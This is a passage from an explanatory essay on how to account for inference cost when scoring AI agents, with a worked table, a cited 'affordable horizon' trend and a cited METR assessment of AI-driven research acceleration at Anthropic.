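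But an agent's cost depends on market prices at the time as much as on the agent itself. Suppose an agent completes 60% of a set of eight-hour tasks, and a person would charge $960 per task. Each attempt costs $1,920 when the model comes out and a fifth as much later. The evaluator multiplies the success rate by the human cost divided by the agent's cost, with the ratio capped at 1. The last row of the table assumes that clients pay the human price, but only for successes.

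| | At release | After the price falls |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Cost per attempt | $1,920 | $384 |
| Discounted score | 30% | 60% |
| Cost per success | $3,200 | $640 |
| Average profit or loss per attempt | −$1,344 | +$192 |

The agent's abilities haven't changed, but its score has doubled, and it can now support itself where before it lost money on every attempt. An evaluator who recorded only the 30% would have had no warning of this. Publishing the 60% success rate with the number of tokens used would have let anyone recalculate the profit when the price changed.

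A fivefold drop is plausible, since the cost of a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 fell by about that much in two months, though with a newer model.

*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* offers a better way to include cost. It calculates an affordable horizon, the longest task that an agent has at least an even chance of completing for less than a stated fraction of the human cost. Since 2024, horizons have doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no limit and with limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second of the human cost. If a strict limit halved a model's horizon, later models would make up the difference in about three months at that pace. The limits apply to runs in which agents had no reason to save money, so an agent that knew its budget might do better.

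Some actors would use an agent even when it costs more than a human. A thief using stolen computing pays nothing, and an AI company may value speed far more than savings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. A company that can double its pace of research has little reason to stop using an agent because it costs more per hour than an engineer.
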